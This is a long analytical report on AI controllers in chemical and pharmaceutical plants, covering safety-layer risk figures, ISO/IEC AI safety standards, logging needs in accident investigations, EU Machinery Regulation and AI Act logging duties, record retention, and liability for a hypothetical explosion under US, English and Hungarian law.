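The figure of 0.1 a year needs evidence too. IEC 61511 does not let a company assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 times a year, so 0.1 is close to the best figure a company can claim. The ENEOS model has run for four years without problems, but by the rule of three used for test vials, this shows with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 a year. Showing a rate of 0.1 from experience alone would take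 30 trouble-free years. At 0.75 a year, the accident in the example would happen about once in 2,700 years, even with a separate alarm. Simulator tests and fixed valve limits can help justify a lower figure, and a plant that relies on them should record how.

It is also easy to overestimate how independent safety layers are when calculating risk. In the worksheet for the driverless vehicle, Chambers starts with a navigation error once in ten years and lists four layers: software that detects anomalies (fails 1 time in 10), a remote operator (1 in 10), a second collision-avoidance system (1 in 100) and a hard-wired stop button (1 in 10). Multiplying these figures, which assumes the layers fail independently, gives one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate.

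According to the worksheet, the anomaly detector could fail along with the main AI if both were trained on similar data. Without the detector, the result only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button both depend on a person noticing the problem. If both rely on the same person, and the analyst counts only one of them, the result is ten times worse than the target. Chambers concludes that the independence of layers "cannot be assumed", because AI failures can spread across software boundaries.

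### AI inside safety functions

A company could also put AI in the safety instrumented system itself, for example to recognise a runaway reaction earlier than a fixed temperature limit would. Some safety standards forbid this, and the established ones do not yet deal with AI, as ISO/IEC noted in technical report TR 5469, published in January 2024. The report contains no binding requirements. It offers an example of how to classify AI by its role, which appears in the Indian edition, BIS's *IS/ISO/IEC TR 5469* (2024):

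| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning while in use |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Part of the safety system, making decisions (A1) or only helping, such as with diagnostics (A2) | No |
| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside it, with enough separation to have no effect on it | Possible |

A second scale sorts AI by how well engineers can check it. They can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, and nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report came out. Deep-learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III.

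A controller like the one at ENEOS fits level C better than level D, even though the safety system is separate. The report's example of level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act, and any model that moves valves can do this. If a badly trained controller pushes the pressure to its limit five times a year instead of once in ten years, an unchanged safety system has 50 times as many chances to fail. The level also matters for adaptive models, since the table allows learning in use only at level D. According to ISO/IEC, continuous improvement undermines earlier testing because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers verified.

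A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to ISO/IEC, the first part sets requirements, which would make it stricter than the 2024 report. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed comments in April 2026.

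TS 22440 will matter more because of a change to IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds. A draft of the third edition, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies on its own to Class I software and in combination with TS 22440 to Class II software. It offers no such route for Class III. IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), lists the edition as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. For now, a company that wants AI to trip a reactor has to build its own safety case. According to the IET guide, there is a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend, which companies will have to fill with alternative arguments.

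British regulators have not issued separate rules for AI. HSE says the Health and Safety at Work Act applies to AI as it does to any technology, because the Act sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. Companies must assess the risks, including cyber threats, of any use of AI that affects workplace health and safety, and reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 and is studying how relying on AI affects people's thinking in major-hazard industries. Its approach lets companies use new methods, but they have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough and may discover a misjudgement only after an accident.

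### What investigators reconstruct after an accident

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates serious chemical accidents and publishes its findings. Two of its cases, neither involving AI, show what investigators can learn from control-system records.

On 28 August 2008, a vessel called a residue treater exploded at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two employees who had gone to find out why its pressure was rising. The company was restarting the unit after replacing the vessel and upgrading the control system. From process data, documents and interviews, the US Chemical Safety Board established that staff had departed from the written start-up procedure and bypassed safety devices designed to prevent a runaway reaction. It also found that the pre-start-up review was inadequate and that operators had not had enough training on the new control system.

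On 20 September 2022, flammable liquid escaped from a drum at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire, killing two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that operators had faced a flood of thousands of alarms in the hours before the fire. Investigators can use an alarm log to establish when each alarm sounded, but they need to interview the operators to find out which alarms they had time to think about.

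If a model had been controlling either unit, investigators would have needed more than the usual records:

| Question | Usual record | Extra data for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What was happening in the process? | Temperature, pressure and level histories | The exact readings the model received, after any filtering |
| What moved the valve? | Operator actions and controller settings | Model version, its command, and the command after limits were applied |
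| Which safeguards were off? | Log of bypassed devices | Whether the model received that information |
| What did operators see? | Alarm log | The model's advice, and any alarms it grouped or hid |
| Who approved the arrangement? | Change file and start-up review | Training range, test results and approval of that version |

At Bayer, the training range might have been the most important of these. A model trained on normal operation of the old vessel would have had no training data from a restart with a new vessel, a new control system and bypassed safety devices. Its commands could have looked sensible for the plant it was trained on. Investigators could have discovered this only if the company had kept a description of the training data and logged the readings the model received.

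A model that sorted alarms might have helped at Toledo. But if operators had still missed an important alarm, investigators would have needed to know whether it was on the screen or the model had moved it down the list. A log that records only when the alarm sounded would not show this.

The plant's historian may not hold enough data to rerun the model either. Many historians save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and the model may respond differently to the reduced data. Storing all of a controller's inputs takes far less space than storing images of vials. Fifty 8-byte readings a second come to about 12.6 GB a year, or 63 GB over the five years that OSHA requires companies to keep investigation reports.

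OSHA's process safety management standard does not expressly require a plant to log what an AI model does. It does require the investigation report to state the factors that contributed to the incident, which is very difficult without a record of the model's actions. The log should be on a separate system that uses the same clock as the alarm and safety-system logs, since the order of events within a few seconds may show whether the model caused the upset or was responding to it. Staff should copy the log before restarting the unit, in case the system overwrites old data.

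## Logging duties in the EU Machinery Regulation and AI Act

Unlike OSHA's standard, the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act require some machines and AI systems to be capable of keeping a log before they can be sold. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 and August 2028. Both laws cover less of the AI in drug factories and chemical plants than a reader might expect.

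### What a machine has to record

Suppose a drug company takes delivery of a robot in March 2027 that loads trays of vials. A camera and a model watch the area around the robot and stop its arm when somebody comes too close. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design of such machines in Annex III. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, includes two logs:

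| Log | Machines covered | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing log | Machinery in general | Data on interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after the sale | Five years after the upload |
| Decision data | Machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that can operate with varying autonomy | Data on how software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions | One year after collection |

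The tracing log would show that a technician installed version 2.4 of the robot's safety software on 10 March. The decision data would help show why the camera stopped or failed to stop the arm on 14 May. The regulation does not list the fields for either log, so the manufacturer has to choose them.

Because the five years run from the upload, a log entry can expire while the software it records is still in use. If version 2.4 is still running in April 2032, the entry for its installation may be gone. Section 1.1.9 partly fills this gap by requiring the machine to be able to show at all times which software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. But it sets no retention period, so the plant should copy old entries before they expire.

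Both logs serve "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clause does not give injured workers or the plant's own investigators access to the logs. It probably does not stop a company from keeping a separate log for its own use, but the company should agree on this with the supplier before buying the machine.

A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct it so that it stays safe. The regulation does not explain what correction involves, but for the robot it could mean restoring an earlier version of the model or enlarging the zone in which the arm stops. An emergency stop alone would be a weak form of correction because it leaves the fault in place.

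These duties fall on the manufacturer, but a drug company that builds a robot for its own use counts as one.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. If the term covers only models that continue learning, the one-year log will apply to very few machines, because most models in factories are static.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues for a broad reading that includes pre-trained neural networks and even reinforcement-learning models frozen after training. It reasons that a trained model is hard to predict because its behaviour emerged from learning, and that freezing the parameters does not change this. Intertek sells conformity services and would gain work from this reading, but the regulation gives the reading some support. Under Article 6, uncertainty in existing risk-assessment methods is one reason for putting a dangerous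 category of machinery on the strictest list, and engineers face much the same uncertainty with a frozen deep-learning model.

The wording favours a narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour" that excludes frozen models, which do not evolve after the sale. Annex III requires the manufacturer to assess hazards that could arise after the sale as "an intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and section 1.2.1 refers to a "learning phase". The strictest list also covers systems with self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and the words "self-evolving behaviour" would add almost nothing if every trained model were self-evolving.

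The narrow reading seems better, but if it is wrong, a manufacturer that relied on it will have sold machines without a compulsory outside assessment. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the cautious course is to consult an assessment body early and to keep the one-year log anyway, since records of a robot's safety stops take up little storage.

### When an outside body must assess the machine

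Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves. For some categories they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to do this work. Annex I of the regulation lists the categories in two parts:

| Category | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | Self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions | Always a notified body |
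| Part B | Devices that detect people, logic units that ensure safety functions | The manufacturer, if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| Not listed | Most other machinery | The manufacturer |

Harmonised standards are European standards that give manufacturers a recognised way to show that they meet the law. Part B applies to the person-detecting camera if a supplier sells it separately as a protective device, even if its model is frozen. If the robot's manufacturer builds the camera in, the dispute over frozen models could determine whether an outside assessment is compulsory. Under Part A, the notified body would assess only the AI safety system, not the whole robot.

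These duties do not cover the vial-inspection camera, because it protects patients from defective vials and the regulation's safety functions protect people from the machine. A distillation column is not machinery in the ordinary sense, though its pumps are.

### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For a plant, the most relevant articles are these:

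- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- **Article 14:** people must be able to oversee the system effectively. They need to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it.
- **Article 19:** the provider must keep the automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months.
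- **Article 26:** the deployer must do the same with the logs under its own control. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell workers before using the system at their workplace.

Article 12 of the AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, and not for industrial systems. Article 26 does not expressly require a company to list the people who oversee its AI system, but a company that could not name them would struggle to show that it had assigned anyone.

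A plant can end up with no logs at all, because it has to keep only those under its control. If the supplier runs the system on its own servers, the supplier has to keep the logs, and the plant can see them only if the contract allows it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for a factory, since a medicine can stay on sale for years.

### New dates and a new definition

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. It postponed these four articles without changing them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by the laws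 in Annex I.

A supplier that sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A plant could therefore buy a new shutdown system in 2030 that has no AI Act log.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component", which largely determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimisation, automation or quality control, but Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

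This narrows the definition less than the political summaries suggest. In May 2026, two months before the Omnibus appeared, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpreted the old definition in nearly the same way. The change mostly gives legal force to that interpretation, which manufacturers could previously find only in a draft.

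### Which plant systems are high-risk

AI in a product is high-risk if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product both falls under one of the laws in Annex I and requires a third-party conformity assessment. According to the draft guidelines, a manufacturer cannot avoid this classification by choosing self-assessment under harmonised standards.

Annex I includes the laws on pressure equipment, medical devices and equipment for explosive atmospheres. It does not include the law on medicines. Applied to the systems in a plant, the two conditions give these results:

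| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that monitors gas levels and commands a shutdown | Yes, if the equipment needs third-party assessment | Safety function in equipment for explosive atmospheres |
| AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers protection | Yes, on the same condition | Safety function in pressure equipment |
| AI that moves valves to save steam | Unclear | Depends on what happens when it fails, and whether it is part of a covered product |
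| Camera that inspects vials | No | The inspection machine does not need third-party assessment |
| Chatbot that drafts deviation reports | No | Not part of a covered product |

A lawyer could reasonably call the vial camera a safety component, because missing a glass fragment endangers a patient and the exclusion for quality control covers only aspects unrelated to safety. The camera is still not covered, because an ordinary inspection machine is on neither list in the Machinery Regulation.

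The steam-saving controller is harder to classify. The draft guidelines discuss an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide. By the same logic, a controller like the one at ENEOS could count if a wrong valve movement can overpressurise a vessel.

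The supplier can respond that a separate safety system would prevent the accident, since the guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility of danger. It can also argue that the controller is part of the plant and not of any one vessel. The guidelines weaken the second argument by including AI supplied as an add-on or a remote service. They name system architecture and failure modes as the key evidence, so the plant's hazard analysis is the natural place to settle the question and record the answer.

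Annex III adds certain uses regardless of the product, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network as covered. It excludes a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance, because independent safety systems remain in operation. Chemical manufacturing is not on the list, but a chemical plant that also heats nearby homes should check whether its heating supply is covered.

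Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If a drug company used AI to score how well its reviewers catch a model's errors, the scoring system would be high-risk even if the model was not.

Most AI used under GMP is therefore outside the high-risk rules. So is most AI in chemical plants, except protective systems in certified equipment and perhaps some controllers. The AI Act does not require an automatic log or competent overseers for the vial camera, the deviation tool or an agent that reads batch records, so it does not close the gap in the GMP audit trail clauses.

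### The case for and against moving machinery

If the machinery rules require third-party assessment of the robot's person-detecting camera, the AI Act still classifies the camera as high-risk, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly. This is because the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, which lists laws that deal with AI through their own rules. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 12 and 14, and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

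The argument for the move is that manufacturers faced two sets of rules for one machine, since a safety component could fall under both the AI Act's high-risk regime and the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Cooley calls this dual compliance. In its recitals, the European Union adds that the machinery sector has a specific nature and needs a simpler framework. The delegated act must also provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so on paper the move does not reduce protection.

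The overlap may have been smaller than this suggests. Another recital of the same law describes the AI Act as complementing product legislation "without duplicating" it. The Commission's draft guidelines list several articles that already let a manufacturer deal with both laws in a single compliance framework. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, reports in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

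The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that the safeguards are unsettled until August 2028. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

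The delay for workers is one year, which is shorter than "limbo until 2028" implies, because the AI Act's duties for machinery were originally due to start in August 2027. The Machinery Regulation's logging duties start in January 2027. The forklift is still a good example because, under the narrow reading of "self-evolving", it would not have to record any decision data if its model is frozen. Even if it did record the data, the clause would give the driver no right to see it.

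The list of provisions that the delegated act must reflect omits Article 26, so employers who use AI-enabled machinery will have no duty under the AI Act to assign competent overseers, keep logs or inform workers. General workplace safety law still applies but is less specific. The Commission could not easily fill this gap, because the annex it has to amend contains design requirements for manufacturers. The Omnibus also has no fallback if the delegated act is late.

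The move makes sense for a company that builds robots. A company that uses robots should write the Article 26 duties into its own procedures, since the law will not require it to follow them.

### How long to keep the records

| Rules | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US CGMP (section 211.180) | Batch production and control records | One year after the batch's expiry date |
| EU GMP guide, Chapter 4 | Batch documentation | One year after expiry or five years after certification by the QP, whichever is longer |
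| OSHA standard | Hazard analyses | Life of the process |
| OSHA standard | Incident investigation reports | Five years |
| OSHA standard | Logs of an AI controller's actions | None stated |
| Machinery Regulation | Tracing log | Five years after the upload |
| Machinery Regulation | Safety decisions of self-evolving systems | One year after collection |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer's technical documentation | Ten years after the machine goes on the market |
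| AI Act | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |

When several minimum retention periods apply to one record, the company has to keep it until the last of them ends. The periods start from different events, so the company should compare end dates instead of lengths. Which rules apply also depends on location. A European factory that exports medicines to the United States has to follow both EU and US GMP rules, but OSHA's standard covers only US workplaces.

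Suppose the drug company buys another robot in early 2029. On 14 May its camera detects a person and stops the arm. The stop holds up batch 0731 for 20 minutes, so the company includes the entry in the batch record. The QP certifies the batch on 1 June 2029, and it expires on 31 May 2031. Assume that the model counts as self-evolving, and that the delegated act copies the AI Act's six months:

| Rule | Keep the entry until |
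|---|---|
| Six months, from the delegated act | 14 November 2029 |
| One year, Machinery Regulation | 14 May 2030 |
| One year after expiry, US and EU GMP | 31 May 2032 |
| Five years after certification, EU GMP | 1 June 2034 |

EU GMP sets the retention period, so the company must keep the entry until 1 June 2034. If a medicine's shelf life were more than about four years, the date based on expiry would be later.

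The entry also refers to the version of the model that was running. If a technician uploaded that version on 1 March 2029, the tracing log could expire on 1 March 2034, three months too early. The company would then have a version number but no record of who installed it. Any record needed to understand the entry should last as long as the entry.

Video from the camera may show workers' faces, and EU data protection law does not allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The batch record needs to include the time, length and cause of the stop, but probably not the video. Unless an investigation is open, the company could delete the video after 14 May 2030 and keep the written entry for another four years.

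## Who is liable when a decision was not logged or signed off

A retention period doesn't help if the company never made the record. Often nobody notices that the record is missing until someone gets hurt and looks for a person or company to hold liable.

That search can fail in two ways. In a fault gap, everyone knows what happened and nobody was careless. In a proof gap, somebody probably was careless, but the evidence does not show what happened. A good decision record closes a proof gap, but it cannot close a fault gap and may reveal one by showing that everybody did their job.

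### One explosion, with and without a record

A hypothetical factory dries tablet granules in a stream of warm air. The granules are wet with alcohol, so the fan has to move enough air to keep the vapour too thin to burn. An AI controller from a specialist supplier adjusts the fan. One night in June 2027, the airflow falls by almost half, but not quite far enough to trigger the dryer's independent cut-out. A static spark ignites the vapour, and the blast burns the operator, Dana Ruiz, and wrecks the dryer.

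The company has already sold tablets from eleven batches dried under the same version of the model. All of them passed their tests and harmed nobody.

| | Documented version | Undocumented version |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of model 2.3 | Supplier and factory tested it on alcohol-wet granules, and a safety engineer reviewed the results | Supplier installed it remotely, and the factory did no tests |
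| Sign-off | Helen Marsh, the production manager, and the quality unit | None |
| Log | Inputs, model version and every command | The historian shows that the airflow fell, but not what changed it |
| Findings | The model cut the airflow after a rare mix of cold air and unusually fine powder, which no test had included | The model, Ruiz or the dryer's ordinary controller could have cut the airflow |

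When the decision was documented, the difficulty is establishing fault, whereas without documentation it is proving what happened. The law that applies depends on where the factory is, so this section considers the same explosion under the laws of New York State, England and Hungary.

### Offences that do not require an injury

US regulators can act on the eleven sold batches before anyone knows what caused the explosion. Selling an adulterated drug is a crime, and a drug is adulterated if it was made in breach of good manufacturing practice. The batches are probably adulterated in the undocumented version, because the quality unit never approved a change to the production process. If that approval were on file, as it is in the documented version, the FDA would have to find some other breach.

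Prosecutors can also charge individual managers. The amount of fault they have to prove varies a lot:

| Offence | Who can be guilty | Fault required | Must someone be hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an adulterated drug, US misdemeanour | The company and responsible managers | None, if the manager had the authority to prevent or correct the violation | No |
| The same, as a felony | The same | Intent to defraud or mislead, or a previous conviction | No |
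| Breaking a US workplace safety standard | The employer | Wilfulness | Yes, an employee must die |
| Failing to protect employees, UK Health and Safety at Work Act | The employer | None, but the employer can prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable | No |
| The same, under section 37 | Directors, managers and similar officers | Consent, connivance or neglect | No |

Under *United States v. Park* (1975), US drug managers can be convicted of a violation if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly, and they failed to do so. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found more signs when they returned. Park said he had left the matter to subordinates he trusted, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction.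 A manager who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation has a defence.

Park paid a fine of $250, but a first offence can carry up to a year in prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak.

Under Park, liability comes from a person's position, so a site director gains nothing by keeping their name off the approval form. The director in the undocumented version could have used the supplier's contract to forbid remote installation, and would struggle to argue that they were powerless. But such prosecutions are rare. Under the FDA's procedures manual, staff should consider whether a violation was obvious, risked harm to the public or continued after earlier warnings.

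None of this concerns Ruiz's burns. The federal workplace-safety offence does not apply either, because she survives, but state prosecutors could still use ordinary criminal law.

In England, prosecutors would probably charge the factory over the explosion itself. Once they show that the factory exposed Ruiz to a real risk, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires the employer to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which arose from the death of a dumper-truck driver, the House of Lords held that prosecutors did not have to identify the specific failing behind the accident. Missing records therefore hurt the defence more than the prosecution. The factory can produce its tests and the engineer's review in the documented version, but has nothing to produce in the undocumented one.

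Under section 37, prosecutors must also link the company's offence to an officer's consent, connivance or neglect. For neglect, courts ask whether the circumstances should have prompted the officer to check. A director who knew that the supplier could change the model at night, and never asked who approved the changes, would find it hard to deny neglect. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Marsh might be too junior to prosecute under section 37. In *R v Boal* (1992), which concerned a similar clause in fire-safety law, the Court of Appeal held that a "manager" must have real power over how the company is run.

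### Suing for the injury

To win a negligence claim, Ruiz has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. The standard of proof in US and English civil courts is "more likely than not".

In New York she can't normally bring this claim against her employer. Workers' compensation covers her medical costs and part of her lost wages whether or not anyone was at fault, and in exchange the law bars negligence suits against the employer, with narrow exceptions such as deliberate injury. She gets these payments in both versions, but they don't cover pain and suffering, which gives her a reason to sue the supplier. Similarly, after a conventional robot killed Wanda Holbrook, a technician at a Michigan car-parts plant, in 2015, her husband sued several companies involved in supplying and installing the robots.

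In the documented version, Ruiz can easily prove that the model cut the airflow, but the supplier tested it carefully, so her negligence claim will probably fail. She could instead try strict product liability, which requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. US courts have not settled whether software alone counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but that ruling came early in the case and does not bind courts in New York.

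In the undocumented case, she can show that the supplier was careless to install a new version of the model without the factory's approval, but she will struggle to prove causation. If the three possible explanations are equally likely, the chance that the model cut the airflow is one in three, and she loses. If an expert rules out the ordinary controller, the chance rises to one half, which is still not "more likely than not". Real evidence is rarely this evenly balanced, and an expert might recognise the model's typical pattern of small fan movements in the historian data. A court can sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, but usually only if the defendant controlled the equipment, and the supplier will argue that the factory did.

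Ruiz might also ask the court to penalise whoever is responsible for the missing data. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation, lost it because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it, and cannot replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

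This rule covers only information that once existed. A supplier that deletes its log in the week after the explosion may lose the case for that reason alone, and anyone who does so to obstruct a federal investigation risks up to 20 years in prison. Neither penalty applies to a supplier that never created a log, so a company thinking only about US civil lawsuits could conclude that it is safer to log less. Drug companies have limited room to do this because GMP requires many of the records. But according to the official committee note on the rule, breaking a separate duty to keep records does not by itself prove that a party failed to preserve evidence for the lawsuit.

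English courts are less forgiving when someone failed to make a record they should have made. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a former crew member had suffered hearing loss, and his employer had never measured the noise on its ships, although it had a duty to do so. The Court of Appeal held that when an employer's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. Ruiz could make the same argument about the missing log if she can show that the factory had a duty to keep one.

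In England, she can also sue her employer, even if the employer itself was not at fault. Under the Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969, an employer counts as negligent if a defect in work equipment injures an employee and a third party, such as the manufacturer, was at fault for the defect. It is unclear whether the Act covers software sold separately from the dryer. The Act would not help her in the documented version, where the supplier was not at fault either.

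### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

In Hungary, Ruiz can rely on the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which does not require her to prove fault and expressly treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to include products sold on 9 December.

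A 1985 directive still applies to earlier products. If the supplier sold the controller in 2025 and installed version 2.3 in 2027, a court would have to decide whether the update was a new product or a substantial modification of the old one. The rest of this example assumes the controller itself was new in 2027.

Ruiz can claim against the controller's supplier. If the dryer's manufacturer had built the controller in, she could claim against that company too. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and any authorised representative are also liable. If there is neither, a company that stores and dispatches the product can be liable.

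Ruiz's employer is not liable under the directive simply for using the controller. It could become liable if it developed the controller for its own use, or if it retrained the model without the supplier's involvement and the result was a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, this means a change that increases the risk and that the original risk assessment did not foresee. But a company that modifies a product becomes liable only if it then supplies the product or puts it into service, and the directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product not yet placed on the market. Because the supplier had already sold this controller, the employer could argue that retraining it for internal use falls outside the definition, while Ruiz would argue that the retrained model is a new product.

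The directive covers only some of the losses from the explosion:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruiz's burns and medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Personal injury |
| Her own phone | Yes | Not used exclusively for work |
| The dryer and the building | No | Used exclusively for professional purposes |
| The spoiled batch and lost production | No | Only natural persons can claim |
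| Corrupted production data | No | Used for professional purposes |

It also excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, and nuclear accidents that international conventions cover.

### Proving a defect in Hungary

Ruiz still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The supplier cannot withhold evidence because it contains trade secrets, but the court can protect their confidentiality.

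In the documented version, Article 9 works well if the supplier holds the log. If the log is on the factory's server, Article 9 does not cover it, because the factory is not the defendant, and Ruiz would need to use Hungary's ordinary rules on evidence from third parties. Once she has the log, she can prove that the controller starved the dryer of air. A court could readily find that this was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the supplier's careful testing is not a defence.

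The supplier's one promising defence should fail here. A supplier can avoid liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough, and one more test with cold air and fine powder would have revealed this defect. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that Finland's draft law omits the defence.

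In the undocumented version, there is no log to disclose. A court must presume that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, but a supplier that never had a log has arguably not failed to disclose it. Ruiz can fall back on other presumptions in Article 10:

- **Breach of safety rules:** the court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The directive's preamble includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. This could link the logging duties in the Machinery Regulation and AI Act to compensation, but only for products that those duties cover.
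- **Obvious malfunction:** the court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. An exploding dryer qualifies easily, but Ruiz is suing over the controller, and nobody can show that the controller malfunctioned.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is "likely".

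The last of these fits her case best, but its value depends on what "likely" means. If it means a chance above one half, her one-in-three chance is still too low, and the presumption adds little to the ordinary English or American standard. It adds much more in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact. Reed Smith's law firm alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for "excessive difficulties" and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

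The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions, but it would need evidence of what the controller did. A missing log therefore harms the supplier as well as Ruiz, so the supplier has a stronger reason to keep one than Rule 37(e) provides. It should also keep the log for years, because claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear. Within that limit, Ruiz has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A supplier that keeps logs only for the AI Act's six months could face a claim nine years after deleting its best evidence.

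Courts can also order a party to present evidence in an understandable form, which could matter if the log is several million lines of numbers. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law would let courts order a party to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland would let courts order only changes to how a party presents existing evidence. Neither kind of order can recover data the controller never stored.

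The supplier cannot reduce Ruiz's compensation by blaming the factory for not approving version 2.3, because under Article 13 a third party's failings do not reduce the manufacturer's liability towards her. It can reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, so if the decision was not documented, the supplier has an obvious incentive to suggest that she cut the airflow herself.

If one of the eleven batches had hurt a patient, the drug company would be the defendant because it made the tablets, and Article 9 would cover its batch records and its model's log. Some countries treat medicines differently. Germany's draft left certain medicines under its existing Medicinal Products Act, according to Freeman and colleagues. Hungary limits the state-of-knowledge defence for medicines that patients used as instructed, according to Reed Smith.

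### Which countries have passed the new rules

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and at least five of the 27 have done so. Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in August. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, which covers central and south-eastern Europe, adds Slovakia. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The blogger Januschewsky reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the official gazette published the law on 27 October.

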